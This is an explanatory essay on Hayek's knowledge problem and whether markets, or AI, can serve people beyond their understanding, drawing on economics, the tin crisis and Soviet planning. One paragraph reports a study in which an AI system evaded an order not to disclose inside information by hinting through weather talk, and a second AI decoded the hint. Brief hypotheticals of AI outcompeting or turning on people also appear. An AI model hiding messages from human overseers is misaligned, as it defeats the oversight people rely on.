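# Hayek's knowledge problem as an argument that superhuman collective optimization can serve people

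## The argument that a market too complex to understand still serves people

The twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody can gather in one place all the facts needed to run an economy. These facts are scattered among millions of people, such as which machine is idle this week, which ship has room in its hold, or how badly one household wants something that another could do without. Economists call this the knowledge problem. Hayek's answer was the price system. People's offers to buy and sell set prices, and each person adjusts to those prices without knowing what caused them. When a source of tin fails, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers far away use less without learning why.

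Some writers on artificial intelligence extend this argument to AI. They reason that people already depend on a market they cannot fully understand, and it feeds and clothes them, so an AI they cannot fully understand might do the same. The market argument has the following steps.

1. No person understands or checks what the market as a whole does.
2. The market still meets human wants better than arrangements that people do understand, such as a central plan.
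3. Therefore, being beyond human grasp does not prevent an intelligence from serving people.

The conclusion follows only if the market counts as an intelligence, or is enough like one for its record to bear on AI. The conclusion is also modest, and people often try to draw stronger ones from the argument, which has three versions. The existence proof is only that something beyond human grasp can serve people, and a single good example would establish it. The reassurance is that superhuman AI probably will serve people. One example is not enough to support this, because it requires evidence that AI resembles the market in whatever respect makes the market useful. The design proposal is to build AI systems into market-like institutions, and it requires evidence that such institutions keep working when some participants are far more capable than any person.

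### What Hayek was arguing against

Hayek wrote during a long dispute over whether a socialist economy could do the calculations needed to allocate resources. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not. If the state owns every mine and factory, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices, and planners cannot compare the costs of different ways of making a thing. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela and Truitt quote the economist Robert Heilbroner's account of Lange's method, in which the board lowers a price when stock piles up in its warehouses and raises it when stock runs down. Heilbroner, a socialist, remembered that his generation thought Lange had won. In 1990, with the Soviet system failing, he conceded that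 Mises had been right. Boettke and colleagues side with Mises and Hayek, but they report that the question has reopened. Duncan Foley, for example, points out that while Mises was making his case, Alan Turing and others were laying the groundwork for computers that could tackle calculations of this size.

Foley's point about computers would be decisive if the difficulty were one of computing power. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the difficulty is that no single mind has all the relevant facts about resources and wants. If one did, he wrote, the rest would be pure logic, and economists had already worked out that the best use of resources requires the rate at which users would exchange any two goods to be the same in all their uses. Suppose one baker would give up three kilos of flour for a kilo of sugar, and another would give up a kilo of sugar for one kilo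 of flour. If they swap two kilos of flour for a kilo of sugar, both gain, so the flour and sugar were not yet in their best use. There is something to gain by swapping until the rates match. But a planner is never given a list of all the bakers and their rates. Hayek added that much of what people know about their own circumstances cannot be turned into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters most to the decision.

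Hayek comes closest to the market argument when he rebukes people who wanted "conscious direction" of the economy. He told them that the problem was how to extend the use of resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind", which supports the first premise. For the second, he offered a guarded comparison that stopped short of calling the price system the best possible one. He said that people had stumbled on it without understanding it, and that nobody had yet designed an alternative that preserved certain things even its critics valued, especially each person's freedom to choose an occupation and use what they know.

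Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the facts might just conceivably reach the same solution as the market, but he objected that a planner never gets all the facts. Even a superhuman planner would meet this obstacle unless someone found a way to get the facts to it. Hayek also had little patience with rule by the clever. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Farrell recalls how gleefully Hayek described the "religion of the engineers" of Henri de Saint-Simon, the French utopian who wanted a 21-member Council of Newton to direct the progress of science. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell complains that technology investors have revived that religion, with markets and AI in place of the state. Using Hayek to justify confidence in one very large AI therefore runs against his reasoning, though an argument for many AIs trading among many people is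 at least closer to it.

### From possible to probable to planned

The simplest version of the existence proof is *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. The post lists four common reasons for thinking that AI might threaten human survival: AI is superintelligent, it may improve itself exponentially, it is hard to align (to steer toward what people want), and it is a black box. It then argues that markets have all four properties. People organized by markets produce far more than they would without them. World output grows exponentially. Even defenders of free markets admit to monopolies and other failures. And nobody knows how to make a pencil, an example the post borrows from "I, Pencil", Leonard Read's essay on the countless strangers whose work goes into one. Yet people have lived with markets for centuries,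 so the four properties together cannot be enough to make something a threat to human existence.

This counterexample is sound if markets have the four properties in the sense that worries people about AI, but the post uses the terms loosely. It defines "superintelligent" as better at producing goods and services than unorganized humans. People who fear an AI takeover mean an intellect far beyond human minds at nearly everything, and one commenter referred the author to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for that meaning. The post's title also overstates its argument. Showing that the four properties do not guarantee disaster gives people no reason to be unafraid, and the evidence is that people survived, which does not establish that they were well served.

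The same commenter made a more interesting objection, about bandwidth. Imagine fifteen housecats living behind walls, able to drop things down a chute to one another in exchange for treats. By the commenter's figures, a cat has about 10 trillion synapses and a person about 150 trillion, so the fifteen cats together have as many as one person. The cats might specialize and gain from trade, but the commenter argued that they would never learn abstract mathematics, because offers and treats carry too little information and rivals have trouble passing on anything useful. Hayek saw the narrow channel as the price system's great merit, because each person needed to know so little. I don't think the two views conflict, since they concern different tasks.

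A few prices are enough to direct sugar to the baker who needs it most, but they carry far too little information for people to reason together. The market is superhuman in the number of scattered facts that affect its results. It is not a precedent for an intellect that can out-reason or outwit the people it deals with, so the existence proof covers a narrower kind of intelligence than the one in dispute. The commenter also expected AI-run firms to outcompete people in the market until people could no longer afford the land that feeds them. Another reader thought this worked better as a possible scenario than as a forecast.

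*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), is the fullest statement of this argument. It calls the market economy "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence" and cites Hayek's knowledge problem as the reason central planning must fail. Andreessen argues that markets and technology together form the techno-capital machine, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and that AI is the latest addition to its intelligence. "All the machines work for us," he writes. He points to three centuries of rising living standards and to the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates, with the rest going to everyone else. He also holds that comparative advantage, the gain from specializing even when someone else is better at everything, will keep people in work at any level of technology.

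All of this evidence comes from economies in which people did the buying and most of the work. Andreessen argues that markets serve people because of market discipline, meaning that when buyers stay away, the seller learns or goes out of business. This reason has nothing to do with markets being hard to understand. Market discipline is part of price feedback, the signals and penalties that sellers receive through what people buy, at what price, and what they refuse. Where discipline is missing, he warns, "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". His argument therefore offers reassurance about an AI system only to the extent that buyers can discipline it. Customers can put some of that pressure on a chatbot they pay for and can cancel, but not on a system that can get money and computing power without pleasing anyone.

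A person can admire markets without accepting that they will keep serving people. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* is by an economist who has a Chicago doctorate and has written a free-market textbook. The economist credits markets with making most people in rich countries better off than medieval kings, but now thinks that markets are probably leading the world toward an AI that nobody can control and that kills everyone.

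The design proposal comes from Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, who wrote a book on cooperation and technology for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Peterson co-founded. In the chapter on AI, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, they write that "civilization itself is already a superintelligence that is aligned with human interests". They call it superintelligent because it combines the abilities of people and institutions to solve problems that none could solve alone, and aligned because it increasingly favors voluntary cooperation, in which each party gains by its own standards. Duettmann (2024) explains in *Gaming the Future* that people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from, so voluntary dealings tend to make some people better off and nobody worse off. This fairly describes the two parties to a trade but leaves out bystanders,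 such as the people downwind of a factory.

They advise admitting AI systems into this civilization as participants and not building an "AGI singleton", a single AI that dominates the world. A singleton would need the right values, they argue, and philosophers have never agreed on what those are. A rival power that expected one would also have a motive to strike first, even if a singleton could never be built. Their model is a framework of simple rules with no central planner, and they draw examples from software and politics. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, enforces a few fixed rules under which specialized programs make requests of one another. The framers of the US Constitution set institutions against each other because they did not expect those who governed to be angels. The three argue that people need not worry about the AIs' goals so long as every dealing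 is voluntary and no participant is dominant.

The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges a weak point in the argument, citing a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft. The system was ordered not to disclose the information but was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about the stock, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the warning, but a second AI decoded it and changed its investment advice. The chapter adds that people are bad at faking and that much of civilization's stability depends on this. This bears on the second premise, because the market's good record comes from dealings among people who could hide only so much from each other. That record cannot show how the same rules would work among participants who can hide nearly anything. The chapter proposes combining safeguards, such as choosing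 an agent carefully, inspecting its internals, limiting what it may do and monitoring the results, so that one covers for the failures of another.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes a related argument. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive.

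### Other lessons from the same likeness

Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi accept that markets exceed human understanding but take no comfort in it. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi joked that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was over by 1918. The industrial revolution had already produced "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing" in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which treat people "like straw dogs", the ritual figures that worshippers in ancient China discarded after use. When chatbots arrived, he and Farrell classed language models with these systems. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a note on their joint essay, Shalizi describes the models as recent and still minor examples and points out that the older systems run on human beings.

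Markets, bureaucracies, democracies and language models all compress knowledge. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) explains that a battery maker need not know how anyone mines lithium, only what it costs. Bureaucratic categories provide a similar summary for officials, opinion polls for politicians, and language models for people who want the gist of what millions have written. Each summary makes a huge body of knowledge usable by throwing most of it away. Farrell denies that any of these systems is intelligent, and if he is right, the argument would fail at the step from markets to AI. He also notes that Hayek himself thought markets incapable of justice. The economist Brad DeLong is more willing to describe such systems as intelligent. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (DeLong, 2025) calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems that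 have both built modern life and haunted it.

The comparison weakens the second premise most. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, observe that market prices may leave out harms such as carbon emissions, and that including them, for instance through a carbon tax, requires a government. Deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission exist because people fought for them over many years. If so, the market has served people well in combination with the laws and agencies that restrain it, many of which people designed on purpose. An optimist who cites the market's record has to take them into account.

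Farrell and colleagues' account of AI itself has held up less well. They argued that large models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that making the models bigger would not change this. Developers have since turned language models into AI agents, which take actions such as negotiating or buying on someone's behalf, and the comparison to a library catalog fits these agents poorly. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The point about compression holds either way, since an agent can also act on a lossy summary.

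More hostile writers call the market a superintelligence but deny that it is aligned. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* treats the difficulty of aligning AI as a special case of one built into capitalism. In *Aligned Economic Systems*, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) call the global financial system a misaligned superintelligence. They say its objective function, the quantity an optimizer is set to maximize, is the total number of transactions. As evidence, they cite outcomes that nobody wants and nobody can stop, such as climate change. These outcomes show that a market can produce results its participants would reject, but not that it maximizes transactions or any other single quantity. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson argue that civilization has no objective function and that its safety depends on not having one.

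*A market is a neural network* proposes a mechanism for this suspicion. Engineers train a neural network by measuring the error in its output and passing corrections back through the layers, adjusting each connection slightly to reduce the error. The author suggests that money carries the corrections in a market. When consumers pay for what they like, the firms they pay buy more from their suppliers, which then expand. The author admits that the parallel is sketchy. A commenter rejected it altogether, arguing that a trained network can handle inputs it wasn't trained on, while a market only adjusts after the fact. The author replied that markets also adapt to new conditions and never stop training.

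The essay's main worry, which does not depend on the parallel, is that sellers discover whatever people will pay for, including what they cannot stop paying for. The same process that supplied cheap clothing also supplied opium and the infinite scroll. For most of history, meeting demand usually did people good, so few had reason to distinguish the two. They may diverge as sellers get better at finding cravings. The essay opens with a bad AI that does every task people give it until they have grown incompetent, and only then turns on them. Such an AI would provide good service until that point, so good service in the past is weak evidence for the reassurance.

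A comment under another LessWrong post, *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, points out a difference that both the hopeful and the hostile comparisons tend to overlook. The commenter wrote that people may already live with a misaligned superhuman optimizer, but that capitalism to date "is built out of humans". Firms have had to pay people because they needed human labor. If capitalism came to consist mostly of AI, there might be no market for that labor and no reason for the system to keep people fed.

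## The tin market: how a price carries knowledge that nobody holds

Manufacturers use tin in solder, bronze and the coating of steel cans. In his 1945 essay, Hayek used tin to illustrate how a shortage spreads through prices. The shortage can begin when someone finds a new use for tin or when a source of supply disappears. The few people who learn directly of the event bid for the available tin. As the price rises, some other buyers switch to another material, which then becomes scarcer and more expensive too. The adjustment spreads from these substitutes to their own substitutes, and to the goods that people make from any of them.

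Hayek thought it "very significant" that users need not know which of the two events happened. A canner should use less tin in either case. He compared producers to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He expected tens of thousands of people to economize without being ordered to, though perhaps only a handful would know the cause. Each person sees only a small part of the market, but these parts overlap, so the news spreads through many intermediaries.

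### What a statistician would lose

Hayek was interested in what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He would leave scientific knowledge to experts, but he thought that nearly everyone knows something useful that the experts do not. An estate agent, for example, knows which opportunities are open this week, and an arbitrageur knows that a commodity is cheaper in one town than in another. Hayek complained that people look down on those who profit from such knowledge, as though everybody should already have had it. He thought the economic problem was how to make it available.

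Suppose a planner asks every tin user for last year's consumption and adds up the answers. The total may barely change from year to year. Hayek argued that it stays steady only because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver. The total doesn't record those adjustments, and the planner can't use it to make the next one. The planner also doesn't know things the survey didn't cover, such as what a canner would do if tin cost a fifth more. The canner may not work that out until it happens. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make such decisions, and that the price gives him the summary he needs of what is happening everywhere else.

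### Twenty tonnes short

In a hypothetical market, three firms buy tin. A solder maker will pay up to $50 a tonne for 40 tonnes, a canner up to $30 for 40 tonnes, and a toy maker up to $20 for 20 tonnes. The mines supply 100 tonnes, and at $15 a tonne all three firms buy as much as they want. Then a mine floods, and supply falls to 80 tonnes.

At $15 the firms still want 100 tonnes, so sellers run out and find they can charge more. Once the price passes $20, the toy maker stops buying and the 80 tonnes go to the other two. If sellers asked for more than $30, the canner would stop buying too and 40 tonnes would go unsold. The price therefore settles between $20 and $30. The table compares this outcome with other ways of saving 20 tonnes.

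| Who uses less | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Toy maker gives up 20 tonnes | 20 × $20 = $400 |
| Canner gives up 20 tonnes | 20 × $30 = $600 |
| Solder maker gives up 20 tonnes | 20 × $50 = $1,000 |
| Every firm gives up a fifth | (8 × $50) + (8 × $30) + (4 × $20) = $720 |

The price rise produces the cheapest cut. A planner who knew nothing about the three businesses might well choose the equal cut, which looks fair but costs $320 more. Nobody in the market has seen this table. Each firm knows its own figures, and the sellers know only whether they are running out of tin.

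The canner's limit of $30 summarizes other facts. It may depend on the price of glass jars, which depends on the price of the fuel that heats the glassworks, so a fuel shortage can affect the tin price even if no tin trader hears of it. Mine owners respond to the price too. An owner who spends $18 to produce a tonne would lose money at $15, but can now reopen and sell to the toy maker for up to $20. An owner who spends $22 can't profit, because the toy maker is the only customer for the extra tin and won't pay that much. That mine should stay shut, since its tin would cost more to produce than it is worth to the toy maker.

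The figures measure what firms will pay, so a rich buyer can outbid a poor buyer who needs the tin more. The results also depend on each buyer taking the price as given. With only three buyers, the canner might do better by pretending to need just 20 tonnes. The three firms would then ask for 80 tonnes in total at $15, and the price need not rise. The canner would gain $15 on each of 20 tonnes, or $300, instead of the $200 it would gain by buying 40 tonnes at $25. The market would then produce the $600 cut instead of the $400 one. Hayek's example avoids this problem because it has tens of thousands of users, none of whom can move the price much by buying less.

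### What economists have proved about prices

According to the first welfare theorem, the best-known formal result in favor of markets, any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, people want to buy exactly as much of every good as others want to sell at the going prices. Pareto efficiency means that no rearrangement can make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

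To prove this, suppose a rearrangement of the same goods makes one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must receive a bundle that costs more than they could afford, because otherwise they would already have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, since they could then have bought it and had money left for something more. The rearranged goods would therefore cost more in total than the original goods. But they are the same goods at the same prices, so no such rearrangement exists.

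The theorem assumes that people always want a little more of something, that nobody can influence prices, and that everything people care about has a price, so it does not cover unpriced harms such as smoke from a smelter. Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. Segal (2006) points out in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that giving everything to one person achieves it without any communication.

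Segal adds that the theorem does not settle Hayek's question, because it shows only that prices are enough to confirm an efficient allocation. Some other method might do so with less information. The second welfare theorem does not settle the question either. It states that, under further assumptions, someone who knows everything about an economy can construct prices to support any efficient allocation, but that person could impose the allocation directly, without prices.

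Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, came closer to Hayek's question by asking how few numbers people would have to communicate. In Segal's description of their test, an all-knowing outsider proposes an allocation and has to convince people that it is efficient. The outsider makes an announcement, and each person accepts or rejects it based only on their own situation. In a price system, the announcement consists of the prices and everybody's trades, and people accept if they can't afford anything they like better.

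The price system needs *N*(*L* − 1) numbers to coordinate *N* people trading *L* goods. Only relative prices matter, so *L* − 1 prices are enough. What each person buys must equal in value what they sell, so their trades in all but one good determine their trade in the last. One person's trades also follow from everyone else's. The total is (*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1). A thousand people trading a hundred goods need 99,000 numbers, of which only 99 are prices. A full account of everyone's tastes would take infinitely many. No method can coordinate them with fewer numbers than the price system, except those that give everything to one person. James Jordan later proved that only the price system uses this few numbers without making anyone accept a trade that leaves them worse off.

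The proofs assume that goods can be divided finely and that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes. They also need a rule against interleaving the digits of two numbers and counting the result as one number. The conclusion depends on the exact form of such rules. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, found that Mount and Reiter's result holds under some definitions of informational efficiency, including the one Walker finds most appealing, but fails under others. Hurwicz and Marschak (2003), in *Finite allocation mechanisms*, obtained counterparts of these results for cases where the number of possible messages is limited.

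*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves a broader theorem. Any procedure for finding the most valuable allocation must reveal enough information to construct supporting prices, even if nobody mentions a price. Suppose a committee sends the three tin users questionnaires and decides that the toy maker should go without. It can be sure this is the best choice only if it has learned that a tonne is worth at most some amount to the toy maker and at least that amount to each of the other two. At that price, the toy maker would decline to buy and the others would buy. The theorem holds even if everyone answers honestly, so it does not depend on the power of prices to motivate people.

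Hayek had similarly argued that even a single mind controlling a small economy would have to assign a number to each scarce resource. The theorem specifies what a planner has to know, but people's bids are only one source of that knowledge. A planner that could infer the toy maker's limit from other evidence would need to ask people for less information.

The prices that Nisan and Segal's theorem calls for can be too numerous to serve as a summary. When goods come in indivisible units and their value depends on the combination, as with radio licences for neighboring regions, each bidder may need a separate price for every possible bundle, and thirty licences make more than a billion bundles. Tin is a much easier case, and so a favorable example for Hayek, because an exchange sets standards that make one tonne as good as another. For identical units, Nisan and Segal found that people can get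 very close to the best allocation with little communication.

Prices also cannot be used to confirm that an allocation meets some goals people might have. Segal considers a rule that gives an object to whoever values it most, then makes the winner pay the loser enough to leave both equally well off. The payment has to rise with the winner's valuation. But a winner who accepts a price would also accept it if the object were worth twice as much to them, so their acceptance doesn't show how much they owe.

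### Getting to the right price

These results concern recognizing the right prices once someone proposes them. There is no all-knowing outsider to propose them, so people have to find them. Economists usually describe this search with a rule in which a good's price rises in proportion to unmet demand and falls in proportion to surplus. In *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, Scarf (1960) constructed economies in which this rule never reaches the right prices.

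In his simplest example, three people each own one unit of a different good. The first owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, as people want left and right shoes. The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. If the three prices are equal, everyone swaps half of what they own and all demand is met, but if the prices start out unequal, they cycle forever.

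Scarf proved this by showing that the sum of the prices' squares, *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃², and their product, *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃, stay constant as the prices move. Suppose the sum of squares is 3. If all the prices are 1, their product is 1, and any other set of prices with the same sum of squares has a smaller product. Prices that start with a smaller product keep it, so they can never all become equal.

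Scarf built further examples with less extreme tastes and concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon". The rule does work when all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one increases the demand for each of the others. Tin and aluminum are substitutes as materials for cans, but tin and lead may not be, because manufacturers melt them together to make solder. Scarf acknowledged that his rule might misdescribe how prices move, or that real tastes might be less likely to cause instability than those in his examples. But *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports that when people traded in laboratory markets, average prices circled in the direction he had predicted.

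More information can remove the instability, but it takes a lot. One rule that is certain to reach equilibrium uses the unmet demand for every good and how that demand would respond to a small change in each price. For a hundred goods, that means about 10,000 responses on top of the hundred figures for unmet demand. *Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari, 1978) proved that no rule certain to reach equilibrium can use substantially less information. *Iterative Price Mechanisms* (Saari, 1985) then showed that if prices move in steps, any rule that uses only a finite amount of information about unmet demand fails in some economies, even ones with just two goods. Finding an equilibrium may therefore take far more information than the small announcement that confirms it.

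In Hayek's defense, he never promised equilibrium. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, writing for the economics site VoxEU, note that he took little interest in its properties and valued competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown. In the tin example he claimed only that users "move in the right direction". But the efficiency theorems apply only in equilibrium, so Hayek can't use them to defend a market that is still on its way there. Scarf's orbits also give reason to doubt that the market is moving in the right direction, since each correction in one market upsets another.

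Expensive information creates another limit. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that a price cannot reveal everything traders have paid to learn. Suppose a trader pays to inspect tin mines and finds that output is about to fall. If the price immediately reflected this discovery in full, everyone else would learn it for free and the trader could not recover the inspection's cost. Traders would stop inspecting mines, and there would be no discoveries for the price to reflect. Some information has to stay out of the price for a while so that people have a reason to look for it.

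Bowles, Kirman and Sethi add that reading prices as signals can destabilize a market. When a price rises, people may infer that others know of a shortage, so they buy and hoard in the hope of selling later. Their buying pushes the price up again, which looks like further evidence of a shortage. Hayek assumed that such profit-seeking would steady prices on average.

Something like this happened to tin a few years before its market collapsed. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, recounts that the Malaysian government secretly bought large amounts of tin in the early 1980s to drive up the price, and for a time it succeeded. In Hayek's example, it doesn't matter whether the price rises because of a flooded mine or a new use, since somebody needs the tin in both cases. But when the buyer is a government that means to keep the tin in a warehouse, users go without for the sake of a need that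 does not exist, and they cannot detect this from the price.

### The price that a council held up

Malaysia also belonged to the International Tin Council, through which governments had been managing the price openly since 1956. The Council ran the International Tin Agreement, a series of treaties between tin-producing and tin-consuming countries. As *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* (Rogers, 1990) explains, the members agreed on a floor and a ceiling for the price, and a manager with a reserve of tin and cash, called the buffer stock, had to buy at the floor and sell at the ceiling. The members could also limit their tin exports.

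The members wanted to prevent unemployment among miners and, from the mid-1960s, to raise the earnings of poor countries that exported tin, aims that a buyer's bid for tin does not include. While prices trended upward over the long term, the arrangement made money because the manager bought at low prices and sold at higher ones. Rogers points out that the danger lay in a falling trend. A manager who is slow to recognize one spends all the cash defending a price floor that is too high, and is left with metal that is losing value.

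Such a trend began at the end of the 1970s. Between 1978 and 1983, according to Rogers, the world produced about 110,000 tonnes more tin than it used, although the Council was restricting exports for part of that time. Mallory reports that in 1981, at the start of a deep recession, consumption fell to 85% of production. The Council responded by raising its price range. In 1982 the manager bought more than 50,000 tonnes, well over a quarter of what the world used in a normal year.

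| Year | Average London price per tonne (Rogers) | Buffer stock purchases in tonnes (Mallory) |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | £7,301 | 51,665 |
| 1983 | £8,601 | 2,415 |
| 1984 | £9,212 | 6,727 |
| 1985, to October 23 | £9,481 | not given |

The price in London therefore kept rising during a glut, partly because of exchange rates. The Council set its floor in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, and the pound was falling against both. In pounds, the floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985.

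Producers outside the agreement responded to the high price much as Hayek would have expected. Members cut their exports by almost 40%, but Brazil, which had the cheapest mines in the world and had refused to join, increased its exports by more than half in 1984. Smugglers in Southeast Asia put a similar amount of tin on the market. High-cost mines in Bolivia stayed open. Rogers reports evidence that high prices in the 1970s had already pushed manufacturers toward other materials. These were all sensible responses to the price, but together they made the surplus worse because the price reflected the Council's purchases as well as people's need for tin.

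The manager borrowed to keep buying tin. Banks lent 70% to 75% of the value of the tin in the warehouse, which paid for more tin, which served as security for another loan. The manager also arranged for dealers to buy tin and sell it to the Council later. Until then the tin belonged to the dealers, so it did not count toward the agreement's limit of 62,823 tonnes or appear in the Council's published figures. Rogers suspects that the governments on the Council may not have understood how much tin it had committed to buy.

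Some people saw the trouble coming. The Bank of England was worried by early 1984, and in May 1985 the Council's chairman warned its members that the market might collapse. Canada wanted a lower floor, but Malaysia opposed this and had enough votes to block any reduction by itself. The pound recovered that spring, reducing the sterling value of the tin that secured the Council's loans, so the lenders asked for more security. In October the banks froze the Council's credit. On the morning of October 24, the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to report that the money had run out, and the exchange stopped trading tin.

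Tin had sold for £8,330 a tonne the day before. Within weeks it was down to £6,000, and it later fell below £4,000. Mines closed around the world, and tens of thousands of miners lost their jobs. Early in 1986 the Council still had about 85,000 tonnes to dispose of, nearly half a year's world consumption. Mallory puts its liabilities at £900 million, and *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) gives almost the same figure for the default. Rogers mentions debts of over £300 million.

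The collapse supports Hayek's view that the price system works less well when prices become rigid. After the price floor ended, many Bolivian mines shut, Brazilian output rose sharply, and from 1986 to 1988 the world used about 45,000 tonnes more tin than it produced. Rogers concludes that the agreements had kept production away from the cheapest mines. His evidence about buyers is weaker because he found little sign that the much lower price had attracted new customers.

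The episode does not cleanly compare a market with a plan, however, because the Council operated by trading in the market and private firms financed it. Banks and metal brokers had their own money at risk and still failed to discover how much the Council owed, partly because it kept its dealings secret and partly because many of them assumed governments would pay its debts. The market also recovered partly because the producing countries agreed on new limits to supply in 1987, and Brazil went along with them. Rogers cites economists who thought the price floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising against the pound.

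The crisis shows how a price can mislead people for years when a large buyer can put off its losses. A canner who bought too much tin would soon have had to cut back, but the Council could keep bidding with borrowed money. Its mistake therefore grew until the price fell all at once, closing mines across the world.

### Six features of price feedback

In the three-firm example, the price served its users because price feedback had six features. Each case below lacks or alters at least one of them.

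1. Compression: one number stands for many distant facts.
2. Costly bids: a buyer can express a want only by using up part of a limited budget.
3. Right to refuse: no trade happens unless both sides agree to it.
4. Profit and loss: suppliers who fail their buyers lose resources, and those who serve them gain.
5. Repeated correction: mistakes are mostly small, frequent and survivable, so people can learn from them.
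6. Mutual need: suppliers depend on people's money and labor, so they cannot afford to ignore them.

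## Soviet planning: an optimizer without buyers' choices

In 1938, engineers from the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, how to divide work among their machines. The trust had eight machines for peeling veneer and five kinds of wood, and some machines suited some woods better than others. The plan fixed the mix of output, with 10% from the first wood, 12% from the second and so on. The engineers wanted as much veneer as possible in those proportions. Kantorovich published his answer in 1939, and it later appeared in English as *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960).

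Two of the machines illustrate how a better plan could raise output. In a day, machine 8 could peel 5 units of the first wood or 14.8 of the fourth, and machine 6 could peel 3 or 13.5. Peeling a unit of the first wood therefore takes as long as peeling about 3 units of the fourth on machine 8, but 4.5 on machine 6. Although machine 8 is faster at both, in the best plan it peels only the first wood all day, while machine 6 peels only the fourth. With no new equipment, this plan produced 5% more veneer than the simplest solution, in which every machine splits its time according to the required mix.

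With eight machines and five kinds of wood, there are 40 amounts of time to choose, one for each pairing of machine and wood. Kantorovich wrote that standard methods could require solving millions of systems of equations, but his own method took five or six hours.

Problems of this kind are now called linear programming problems. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, gives the general version for a whole economy. Let *y* be the list of quantities to produce, *v* the value of a unit of each product, *x* the resources available, and *C* a table of how much of each resource a unit of each product uses up. The planner looks for the *y* that maximizes the objective function *v* · *y*, the total value of everything produced, while keeping *Cy* ≤ *x*, which means that the plan uses no more of any resource than there is. The plywood engineers did not need a *v* for each wood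 because the plan had already fixed the mix.

### Prices without a market

Kantorovich's teaching example is small enough to show how prices emerge from the arithmetic. A workshop makes an item out of two parts, using three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. It makes 77 complete items a day if each type of machine makes equal numbers of the two parts, and 86 under the best plan.

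To find it, we credit each first part with two-thirds of an item and each second part with one-third. The table shows the daily credit for one machine of each type.

| Machine | First parts per day | Second parts per day | Earnings from first part | Earnings from second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | 10 | 20 | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |
| Turret lathe | 20 | 30 | 13⅓ | 10 |
| Automatic lathe | 30 | 80 | 20 | 26⅔ |

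If the operators choose whichever part earns more, the turret lathes make the first part and the automatic lathe makes the second. The milling machines earn the same either way, so their operators can divide their time to equalize the total output of the two parts. This is the best plan. Each operator needs to know only the two credits and the speed of their own machine, though somebody still has to tell the milling machine operators how to divide their time.

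Kantorovich called these credits resolving multipliers. Economists call them shadow prices: how much one more unit of a scarce resource would improve the best achievable result. The machines have shadow prices too. A fourth milling machine would raise daily output by 6⅔ items and a fourth turret lathe by 13⅓. A second automatic lathe would add about 22, less than its shadow price, because shadow prices are exact only for changes small enough to leave the pattern of work unchanged.

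In the general problem, shadow prices come from replacing each limit with a charge. The planner charges λ for each unit of a resource and maximizes *v* · *y* − λ · (*Cy* − *x*). If the charges are too low, the plan uses more of some resource than is available, and if they are too high, resources sit idle. At the right charges, exceeding a limit and paying the charge cannot improve on the best plan within the limits, and any resource left over has a charge of zero.

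A planner can therefore get compression, the first feature of price feedback, without a market. The planner can also price things that markets leave out. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, points out that a planner can add a limit on pollution to the problem like any other constraint, and its shadow price is the extra production that slightly more pollution would allow.

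### Two proposals that the state turned down

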